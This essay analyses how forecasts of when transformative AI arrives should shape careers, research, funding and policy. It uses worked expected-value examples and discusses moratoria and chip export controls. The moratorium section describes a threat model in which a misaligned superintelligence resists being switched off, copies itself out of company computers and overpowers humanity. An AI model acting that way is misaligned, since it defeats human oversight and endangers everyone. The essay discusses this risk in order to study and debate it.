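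Greenblatt's remaining argument is that work aimed at early arrival also tends to help if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes early. Suppose an early-focused project does 10 units of good if AI comes early and 5 if it comes late, and a late-focused project does 1 unit if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. The early-focused project then does more expected good as long as the chance of early arrival is above 36%. If neither project did any good in the other case, the threshold would be 50%.

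Delaney agrees that it is easier to switch from early-focused to late-focused work than the other way round, because a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. He makes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes years however many people help at the end. Someone who waits until 2035 to start a ten-year project can't finish it by 2040.

One reader doubted Greenblatt's claim that work focused on early AI does little harm if AI comes late. In the reader's view, Anthropic and other companies argue that AI could come soon and that they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and they then push the technology forward. If this makes AI arrive earlier, everyone else has less time for their projects. The objection applies much more strongly to building more capable models than to testing existing ones.

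### What a later arrival makes possible

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill challenged the view that early scenarios obviously have the most leverage. They compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading US companies will very likely build it, in a world much like the present one. Governments will have adopted little AI and agreed on no binding international rules for it. People concerned about safety will have plenty of money, partly from investments in AI companies, but little time to spend it well. If it arrives in 2035, China might be ahead, and businesses and governments will have had years to get used to AI. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and once AI research is automated, progress will probably be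 slower than in the 2027 scenario.

A later arrival gives people more time to build up money, skills and knowledge. The note says the effective altruism community, the source of much of the concern about AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year and could plausibly continue to do so for another 10 to 20 years. The footnotes to the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, explain the range. Todd estimated that the number of people grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Money committed by donors grew by about 24% a year from 2015 to 2021, excluding pledges from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

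Growth in a donor's resources can cancel the advantage that early work gets from neglectedness. If total effort on safety grows by 20% a year, it will be about 4.3 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, so in the direct model one unit of work is worth about 4.3 times as much if AI arrives in 2027 as it is if AI arrives in 2035. But if a donor can turn one unit today into 4.3 units by 2035, the advantage disappears. A researcher who could do useful work now can't save this year's labour in the same way, though they can use the time to learn or to train others.

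Early arrival also leaves less time to spend money well. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety before the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. If the transition comes later and more slowly, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research and that people can still control. Once a system can do a job, a funder can run many copies of it.

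Researchers could also use another eight or eighteen years to find better ways to prevent some important dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, which they have analysed in depth only in the last few years. But people concerned about safety now have unusually close links to the leading AI companies, and Taylor and MacAskill expect these people to lose influence if governments take over AI projects or the lead moves to China.

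### How much the future is worth without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill's main addition is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They separate two ways to do good:

Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if takeover doesn't happen

Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance that takeover doesn't happen

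On one scale, a future after an AI takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. Research on controlling AI mainly has takeover impact, meaning it makes a takeover less likely. Preventing an AI-assisted coup or helping societies reason better mainly has trajectory impact, meaning it raises the value of a future without a takeover.

To estimate the value of a future without takeover, each of them guessed the probability of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming humanity had cleared the earlier ones. The last row shows the product of the four probabilities.

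| Hurdle | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
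| People reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The first row depends heavily on which country gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate all the others. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining one and China a 10% chance. If the United States does, Taylor puts the chance of a coup at 22%. If China does, Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at 50%. The combined chance of these two outcomes is (0.85 × 0.22) + (0.10 × 0.50) = 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both. For 2045, Taylor thinks a US coup is much less likely but gives China a 50% chance of dominance. Both authors expect less haste in 2035 than in 2027, and less Chinese influence than in 2045.

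Taylor and MacAskill calculate from their rounded totals that a 2035 future is worth 1.29 times as much as a 2027 future on Taylor's numbers and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. These figures don't account for how likely each scenario is. For someone who thinks arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival around 2027, the 2027 reductions would have to double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

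The note gives 0.14 as Taylor's total for 2045, but the four factors multiply to about 0.157. With the correct total, Taylor's 2035 future is worth about 1.75 times as much as the 2045 one, instead of 1.93 times. The order of the three dates stays the same.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two hurdles that are hardest to estimate: whose values will prevail and how well people will reflect on them. Taylor describes the numbers for both as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the second. With only the first two rows, a 2035 future would be worth 4% more than a 2027 one on Taylor's numbers and 6% more on MacAskill's.

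Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in the result either. They first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but became much less sure after accounting for China's greater influence. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They want readers to remember that the value of the future belongs in the calculation. Their estimates are too weak to show that 2035 futures are better, but suggest this consideration is fairly small. Even 1.54 is well below 4.3, the factor that neglectedness gives a researcher in the direct model if the field grows by 20% a year.

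That helps explain why their advice differs between groups. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the early scenario, and think funders who want to prevent takeover should focus on dates closer to 2035. For people who mainly want to improve the future after a successful transition, they tentatively recommend scenarios around 2045. Takeover is probably less likely in those scenarios because more people will have worked on preventing it and slower progress will leave more time to respond. If a project would improve a future without takeover by 0.02 on their scale, its expected value is 0.012 when the chance of avoiding takeover is 60%, and 0.016 when it is 80%.

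They admit that takeover could instead be less likely if AI arrives early. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack this advantage. Greenblatt thinks the most persuasive reason to focus on late arrival is the argument about improving the future. He doesn't currently accept that so much of the field's work should aim to improve the future, or that such work has more leverage if AI comes late, but he is very uncertain about both.

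### Planning around the 30th percentile

Delaney's 30th-percentile rule turns these considerations into a single date. He didn't calculate the figure, but Cotton-Barratt's direct model can be used to check it.

If total effort on safety grows by 10% a year, the leverage of a unit of work done today falls at the same rate with each year that transformative AI takes to arrive. On Ruth's forecast, half of the expected value of her work then comes from arrivals before the middle of 2029, leaving out arrivals after 2046, which account for little of the value. She gives transformative AI a 31% chance of arriving by mid-2029, almost exactly Delaney's figure. If total effort grows by 20% a year, the halfway point moves to the start of 2029, her 25th percentile. If today's work attracts so much later work that its leverage doesn't fall at all, as in the growth model, the halfway point moves to spring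 2030, her 43rd percentile. The 30th percentile is a sensible compromise for someone with Ruth's forecast.

Planning for the 30th percentile works badly for Tomas, whose 30th percentile falls after 2046. In the direct model with 20% growth, half the value of his work comes from arrival before the end of 2030, to which he gives only a 2% chance. Later dates are more likely in total, but each unit of his work does far less good if AI arrives then. If his work mainly attracts other people to the field, later dates regain much of their value. A fixed percentile gives the same date for both kinds of work, so Tomas would do better to compare his actual projects across all the dates.

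## Careers, research and funding under each argument

Payoff time is how long a piece of work takes, from its start, to have an effect. The table gives rough payoff times for seven common activities and shows how each activity looks to someone who relies on only one of the two arguments.

| Activity | Rough payoff time | On short timelines | On expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work inside an AI company | Weeks to months | Strong, because it reaches the newest systems | Strong, unless it also speeds up development |
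| Applied safety research | Months to two years | Strong | Strong, though results may not fit later kinds of AI |
| Master's degree | Two years | Usually too slow | Good if it adds a lot of skill |
| Outreach to students | Several years, sometimes less | Weak for school pupils, better for people about to start work | Good, since recruits can bring in others |
| Book | Five years | Has to be several times better than faster work | Good for an author with a strong idea |
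| Founding a research field | Ten years | Very weak | Weak on average, but sometimes extremely valuable |
| Basic theory | Decades of human effort | Weak, unless AI can finish it | Worth some of the portfolio |

Both arguments support fast work, because a project that gives results within six months will be ready in time on almost any forecast. They differ mainly on slow work. Someone who relies on short timelines expects slow projects to miss the dates that matter most, but someone who relies on expected value can count the good a project would do for every possible arrival date of advanced AI, including unlikely ones.

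The top row is more controversial than it looks. When 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025, it gave jobs at AI companies as an example of roles where people can accidentally do a lot of harm. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) suggests that many staff at the leading companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. Outreach may also work faster than people assume. Kairos, which helps people enter the field, worried about short timelines when it started, but says that supporting early-career people is producing results much sooner than it expected.

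### A two-year degree

Levin's example in Multiplier shows how much a career choice can depend on leverage. Someone is choosing between a two-year master's degree and an entry-level policy job, either of which would start in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036.

Levin thinks this person should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be before or after AI reaches any particular milestone. He uses Greenblatt's forecasts, which put the median date for fully automated AI research at March 2031. But Greenblatt places only 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If the importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point is the end of 2034, nearly four years after the median date for fully automated AI research.

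The years after 2036 are the same either way, so the comparison is:

Without the degree = 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60

With the degree = 1.4 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.63

The degree is worth slightly more. But if work before 2029 has three times as much leverage as work in 2029–2036, going straight into a job is worth (3 × 0.15) + 0.45 = 0.90, while the degree is still worth 0.63. The break-even multiplier is 1.2, since (1.2 × 0.15) + 0.45 = 0.63.

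Levin got the factor of three by "crudely repurposing" answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and says it could be totally wrong. But the degree is the worse choice at any factor above 1.2. In Cotton-Barratt's direct model, where leverage falls as the field grows, growth of about 4% a year is enough to make the degree the worse choice. The degree is still the better choice in his growth model, where leverage doesn't fall.

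Ruth and Tomas can do the same calculation with their own probabilities of arrival in each period. The last column shows how much more effective the degree would have to make them if work before 2029 had triple leverage.

| Weights | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | Break-even multiplier | Boost needed at triple leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's decision dates | 15% | 45% | 1.2 | 100% |
| Ruth's arrival dates | 25% | 45% | 0.72 | 167% |
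| Tomas's arrival dates | 1% | 4% | 1.6 | 75% |

Ruth should skip the degree even if early work has no extra leverage. Tomas should take it if the multiplier for early work is below 1.6. If the multiplier is three, he should skip it too, even though he thinks there is only a 1% chance that AI arrives while he is studying.

Levin doesn't rule out getting a master's, though he probably won't return to his own after a four-year leave of absence. He considers a degree a fairly flexible investment because it would still be useful if AI arrived later than expected. Research aimed at late arrival is riskier because it depends on guesses about what AI will be like by then.

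A boost of 40% is also small compared with what some people can gain. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years reaching an influential government position might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He says the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of the work. More precisely, if all dates are equally likely, the best year is when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls.

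A tenfold gain over ten years is about 26% a year. If the field grows by 20% a year and leverage falls in proportion, the graduate's work does about 5% more good for each extra year that AI takes to arrive. The work of an established official whose ability grows by only 5% a year does about 12% less. Todd therefore advises most young people to aim for a scenario in which AI automates AI research in the early 2030s, and says established people can focus on one in which it does so within a couple of years. He also describes a third scenario, in which progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

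### Projects that take five years or more

In his essay for Forethought, Ord lists slow projects that can pay off well, several of them from his own experience. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord didn't know. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but people now tell him it inspired them to start working on these risks. Since Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, they are weak evidence of how often slow projects fail.

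Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including a year or more after publication. He puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time at 1 in 5, so a book keeps 80% of its expected value.

This discount is right if work has the same leverage whenever AI arrives. If work has three times the leverage when AI arrives within five years, a project with immediate results is worth (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.4. The book is still worth 0.8, because it does nothing in the early case, so it is worth about 57% as much as the faster project (0.8 ÷ 1.4). Ord says that neglectedness can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

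The next table applies the same calculation to Ruth and Tomas, counting only arrivals within twenty years.

| Forecast | Share of arrivals within five years | Value kept at equal leverage | Value kept at triple leverage | How much better the book must be at triple leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 80% | 57% | 1.75 times |
| Tomas | 25% | 75% | 50% | 2 times |
| Ruth | 63% | 37% | 17% | 6 times |

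Tomas gives AI only a 2.5% chance of arriving within five years, but that is a quarter of the chance he gives it of arriving within twenty years. He should therefore discount the book slightly more than Ord does, even though he is far more sceptical about AI. If the book would do three times as much good as the author's best fast project, it is worth writing on Tomas's forecast or Ord's, but not on Ruth's.

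Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the next one.

### Which work to do first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on the order of work, Ord pointed out that people foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that a different risk mattered more, that the approach was wrong, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. The same person could achieve more by starting later with better information.

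Other work is more valuable early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, and early training gives people longer to use what they learn. Work that attracts money or people can also lead to much more work later. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make its collapse more likely. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason, since the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

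He concluded that the field should spend the next decade mostly on choosing its direction, building skills and growing, and leave most research on specific risks until later. By his estimate, specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject or help with fundraising.

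This advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. An effort that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, which is close to Ord's hundred hours, but it only doubles in four years. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem on Ruth's forecast, because the models she can test may closely resemble the dangerous ones. So Ord's reasoning now supports direct research for Ruth and still gives Tomas some reason to build up the field.

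### Research for 20 or 50 years from now

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues for much slower work. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, with a median date around 2075. He wrote this before the models of 2026, and recent progress has made those dates hard to defend, but two of his arguments don't depend on them.

One is that early arrival may be hopeless. He thinks that if AGI comes within five years, nobody will have solved alignment and everyone will die. Many people can do nothing to change that, and he thinks they should work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years instead of worrying about it. He suggests, for example, research on enhancing human intelligence. If only people with enhanced intelligence could solve alignment, having them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI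 by a year. Someone who thinks today's safety research has a reasonable chance of working has much less reason to treat early arrival as hopeless.

He also argues that funders who agree with one another can leave slow projects unfunded. Suppose ten funders all correctly believe that fast projects deserve 70% of the money and slow ones 30%. If each funds only the projects at the top of its own list, and those are all fast, slow projects get nothing. Researchers then stop proposing them, and funders see no good ones to support. This could happen under any forecast, and funders can avoid it by checking what the others are funding before they choose.

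### Leaving the work for AI to finish

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to do slow research even if AI is certain to arrive before people can finish it. Once AI systems can do research, someone will have to decide what they should work on. With a half-developed theory, people could give the systems clearer instructions and rely less on the systems' own judgement about what is worth pursuing. This argument mainly supports work on subjects with no immediate use, such as decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and pursue goals.

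In the comments, one reader accepted that a half-finished theory is better than none, but thought short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful, since the same hours could go to testing current systems. In Ruth's original comparison, training new researchers is worth 3.4 units to her and testing is worth 6.3. Suppose a theory project has the same payoffs as training: up to 12 units of good if AI comes late and none if it arrives by 2030. If AI could use the unfinished theory to produce a tenth of the 12 units in the early case, the project would be worth 4.0. To match testing, the unfinished theory would have to yield almost half of the 12 units in that case.

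Readers also disagreed about who would run the AI. One expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, so theorists would need to convince company leaders to pursue their ideas. Another replied that outsiders could buy access to models almost as good as the best. But companies might stop selling their most capable models, and if progress accelerates, a model that is 90 days behind could be far weaker. Another commenter objected that the AI would be misaligned and untrustworthy. If so, theorists should prioritize ways to check an AI's results, since theoretical work that nobody can check isn't safe to hand over to an AI. They could also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier.

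Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, set aside several neglected problems, including the welfare of digital minds. If transformative AI can help solve them, he argues, there is little benefit in working on them now, and if it can't, there is too little time. The exception would be if AI arrives late enough for people to make progress but early enough that they have to start now. He thinks such specific timing is unlikely, though he admits he gave it little thought and is quite uncertain about leaving these problems out. Tomas would find it more likely, since four-fifths of the probability he gives to transformative AI arriving within twenty years falls after 2030. The argument for handing over unfinished research offers another reason to start now, because partial progress could improve what AI does later.

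### How fast to spend money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculate how quickly funders should spend their money. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over how AI is developed, and the rest earns a return:

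Change in capital = return on capital − spending on research − spending on influence

Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Cook guesses that doubling a year's spending increases the resulting growth in the stock by only 23% for research and 15% for influence. Influence also loses half its value in just under three years, because the companies that matter change and more people compete to influence them. Research loses only about 3% of its value a year.

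The two stocks together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. Written as a sum over years, the quantity to maximise is:

Overall chance of success = Σ P(t) × Q(t) × D(t)

P(t) is again the timeline, here for AGI, and Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives in year t. D(t) falls by about 2% a year to allow for other disasters that would make the work useless.

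The next table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, less than the recommended rate for every combination of timeline and difficulty. With a median timeline of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best spending schedule gave a 39% higher chance of success than spending a constant 4% a year. With a 2050 median and a hard problem, the improvement was less than 2%.

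A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, but slower if it is far away. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with plenty of time can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, while a funder with little time has to spend what it has and hope that is enough. The 2030 column was for a median that was then eight years away, which would now be 2034. Ruth's median is four years away, so her case is more urgent than any in the table. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two columns.

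In the model, it only occasionally makes sense for someone who expects AGI soon to save for a late arrival. The chance of success has to be low now but able to rise steeply in the next few decades, with little risk of another disaster in the meantime. Influence also has to stay affordable or matter little. Spending fast while expecting AGI late makes sense when research can't replace influence and influence either fades or becomes expensive quickly. That resembles Tomas's position if he thinks AI companies and governments will soon be harder to reach.

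The funder also does much better if it gets a warning that AGI is close. A warning that leaves time to spend 10% of the money over six months improves the result by 36%, and one that leaves time to spend 20% over a year improves it by 56%. Surprisingly, expecting such a warning also makes it better to spend more before it comes.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes only five. The model doesn't include the option of spending to delay AGI. It also does a poor job of accounting for research paid for by other people, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness for long timelines.

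The inputs also included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half of the effective altruism community's estimated $32.3 billion. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Without his fortune, the community's money had grown by about 6% a year since 2015, far below the 20% assumed for 2022. Assuming slower growth lowered the best rate of spending, but it was still above funders' actual rate. So the conclusion that funders were spending too slowly is more reliable than any particular figure.

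### What large organisations are doing

Funders have since sharply increased their spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its 2025 giving to all causes at just over $1 billion, about as much as it expected to commit to AI alone in 2026. Cook and Corlouer recommend spending rates as shares of capital, so these dollar amounts alone don't show whether Coefficient has reached them.

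Shorter timelines are one of the funder's reasons. It also expects a wave of new donations, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well. They need time to hire and plan, so the funder considers money today more useful than money in two years. Tomas could accept the reason about donations without changing his forecast. The head of the funder's AI safety grantmaking also thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

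Coefficient has a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of possible dates. It now makes decisions faster, including decisions about slow projects. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, which could take years to produce results. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

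Staff time now limits Coefficient Giving more than money does. Coefficient's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that as timelines shortened, staff shifted towards filling gaps for which they had received no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among proposals, so they closed a call for applications to make room for it. Donors who want to spend faster may therefore first need more people who can find and assess projects.

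80,000 Hours (2026) relies on both arguments in its current strategy. It expects that AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work will probably exist by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. The charity chose this cautious date so that the page would stay accurate for longer, and warns readers not to treat the date as its current forecast. It also argues from the possibility of extinction, the small number of people working on the problem, and the chance to shape laws before they are settled. It considers expected value important but doesn't take the calculations literally. Tomas would reject the 2040 date but could accept the rest.

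When it shifted its focus to AI in 2025, the charity suggested that other people consider work that would produce results sooner. It also cut back on building the wider effective altruism community. In the interview, Todd says he once preferred that slower work because a community interested in doing good could switch to whichever problem turned out to be most urgent, and each person who joined could bring in others. As timelines shortened, he came to think the case for working directly on AI was stronger. He almost wishes he had switched in 2015 or 2016, when 80,000 Hours first encouraged people to move into AI, because many who did now have senior positions.

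### Does the field already favour early arrival too much?

Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are neglecting projects that take five or more years. He sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. Dickens thinks that work for short timelines is the neglected kind, and that it would be even if early arrival had only a 10% chance. He believes the large majority of current safety work is most useful if AI is at least 20 years away, but he gives no breakdown of projects to support this, and his report's summary puts the cut-off at 15 years.

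Levin falls between them. He triples the leverage of work before 2029 and cuts the leverage of work after 2036 to a third, which gives 44% of the weight to the period before 2029, 24% to 2029–2032, 19% to 2033–2036 and 13% to later years. He isn't sure that the field's actual effort differs much from this split.

Ord's and Dickens's observations could both be right, because Ord describes the work people call for and Dickens describes the work they do. People may call for fast work because they see too little of it. Ord and Dickens may also classify the same work differently. Dickens counts much policy research as slow because someone still has to turn it into law. A study of how current language models work could count as early because of its subject, or as late if it would take ten years to produce a usable safety method.

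The available figures mostly describe who pays and for what kind of work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists funders that together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. It doesn't break the money down by how soon the work is expected to produce results. Dickens cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it. That suggests a shortage of advocates, but doesn't show which arrival dates for advanced AI the researchers have in mind.

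A proper count would need an estimate of what each grant or job achieves if AI comes early and if it comes late. Many would do well in either case. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Both organisations can produce useful results within months, and they would be larger and more experienced if AI took another ten years to arrive.

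## Public policy under each argument

Ruth can choose a job based on her own forecast, but a government that acts on the same forecast burdens everyone who disagrees with it. So which argument can support a policy depends a lot on how much of a burden the policy would be if transformative AI turned out to be distant.

### The argument for a moratorium

The most burdensome of the main proposals is a moratorium, a ban on developing the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call for one in their 2025 book, which gives the fullest version of the argument that does not depend on timing. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the treaty they want, under which countries would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

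1. Someone will eventually build superintelligence unless governments prevent it. Companies are trying to, they expect to profit from it, and no law of physics rules it out.
2. Developers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the system will do.
3. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, in the way that a chess program plays to win.
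4. The goals will probably differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and those people ended up craving ice cream.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would come into conflict with humanity.
6. Humanity would lose.

Conclusion: if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

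None of these premises contains a date. MIRI adds that many of the problems appear only once a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first try and couldn't correct their mistakes as they went along.

The argument is independent of the date only while safety methods stay roughly as poor as they are now, because it refers to "today's methods". If superintelligence arrived in 2060 and engineers had by then learned to choose a system's goals and check them, the conclusion would no longer follow. MIRI thinks such methods are possible in principle but sees them as a long-term hope, and its most confident statements concern AI built within about a decade.

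Kraus finds the argument's comparison with evolution weak because no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and change course. Kraus also argues that AI might help people solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to do this would be too dangerous to trust, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to help and still safe.

The second gap is in the last premise. To take over, a superintelligence might have to copy itself out of a company's computers, develop new weapons and defeat billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI systems. People can make each step harder. The third gap is the assumption of a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Without that break, developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

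These objections make it hard to defend a figure like MIRI's 90%, but they don't show that the danger is small. Kraus still concludes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. This is the expected-value argument, and for anyone who relies on it, the date and the cost of a moratorium matter again.

### Must the danger be both likely and near?

Critics of the book object that a halt is so costly that it makes sense only if the danger is both likely and near. They say nobody would be demanding one today if superintelligence were almost certainly many decades away.

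To estimate roughly how far this is right, suppose countries need five years to negotiate a treaty, which then blocks transformative AI completely from 2032 to the end of 2046. Ruth puts the chance that it would otherwise have arrived in those years at 32%, and Tomas puts it at 7.5%. The table values a life at $10 million, as before, and counts only people alive today. The last column shows the most the treaty could cost each citizen per year and still be worthwhile.

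| Forecast | Chance that everyone dies if AI arrives | Chance that the treaty prevents this | Highest acceptable yearly cost per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 10% | 0.75% | $5,000 |
| Ruth | 10% | 3.2% | $21,000 |
| Tomas | 90% | 6.75% | $45,000 |
| Ruth | 90% | 28.8% | $190,000 |

Tomas thinks AI will probably not arrive in the next twenty years, but if he accepted MIRI's view of the danger, he should still be willing to pay more than twice as much for a moratorium as Ruth should on the milder view. The danger doesn't have to be both likely and near to justify a moratorium, but if it is neither, the case becomes fragile. Someone earning $50,000 a year would lose $5,000 a year under a moratorium if AI would otherwise have raised their income by 10%. If the treaty blocked only half of the risk, all the figures in the last column would halve.

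Supporters reply to critics that a treaty takes years to build and nobody can know when AGI will arrive. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues that a breakthrough as important as the transformer could leave AGI only a few months of training away, so the rules have to exist beforehand. If governments began negotiating when AGI was clearly two years away and the treaty took five years, it would come three years late.

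This reply helps Ruth less than it seems to, because if a treaty took five years to come into effect, more than 60% of the arrivals she expects by 2046 would already have happened. For Tomas, the figure would be only a quarter. Ruth's forecast makes a halt more urgent, but it also gives her reason to look for something faster than a treaty, such as an agreement among the few leading companies.

### Asking for a pause whatever the date

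Elmore argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that asking for a pause makes sense on any timeline, because the request doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. Dickens agreed in the comments that slowing AI down works in the most possible futures, especially if a treaty slows every developer at once. Another reader thought that if people need a policy against existential risk, it hardly matters whether they have five years or seven.

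Others replied that the request could stay the same while the timing changed nearly everything else about the campaign. Timing helps determine which US administration will make the main decisions, and whether the people making them will remember what campaigners said in 2025. It also affects how quickly a campaign should spend its money, and whether there will be a "warning shot", an accident that alarms the public while there is still time to act. Elmore starts from the claim that the risk is "too high and too close". Her request holds whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2035, but someone who expects it in 2100, or who thinks it will be fairly safe, has much less reason to join her.

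One reader raised Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most, when AI is improving extremely fast. Elmore thinks timing the request this way is too clever, because people need time to get used to an idea, and a warning shot will mainly help the case for a pause if they have already heard that a pause could prevent such accidents. Another reader cited research on US presidents, which found that getting laws passed increases their influence instead of using it up. This supports pushing early for a pause that campaigners can win, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of asking for one for years and failing.

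### Export controls and the year 2035

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In his Forethought essay, Ord uses these controls as an example of a policy that could help or backfire depending on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the controls may have kept China behind when it mattered. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. By then China might also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Ord says the White House considered the risk that the controls would backfire when it drafted them, but was focused on shorter timelines.

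Suppose the controls do 10 units of good if AI arrives by the end of 2030 and 5 units of harm if it arrives between 2031 and 2046. Their expected value is (0.50 × 10) − (0.35 × 5) = 3.25 units using Ruth's probabilities and (0.02 × 10) − (0.08 × 5) = −0.2 units using Tomas's. With these amounts of good and harm, the controls are a good idea only if early arrival is at least half as likely as late arrival.

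Someone who decides that the future is worth a thousand times more than they thought has to multiply both the good and the harm by a thousand, so high stakes can't settle a question like this, and Tomas will still oppose the controls. The expected-value argument can justify spending on AI risk without an early date, but anyone applying it here needs a forecast to know whether the policy helps at all. A government can't avoid the problem by planning to lift the controls in 2031, because the Chinese factories would still be there.

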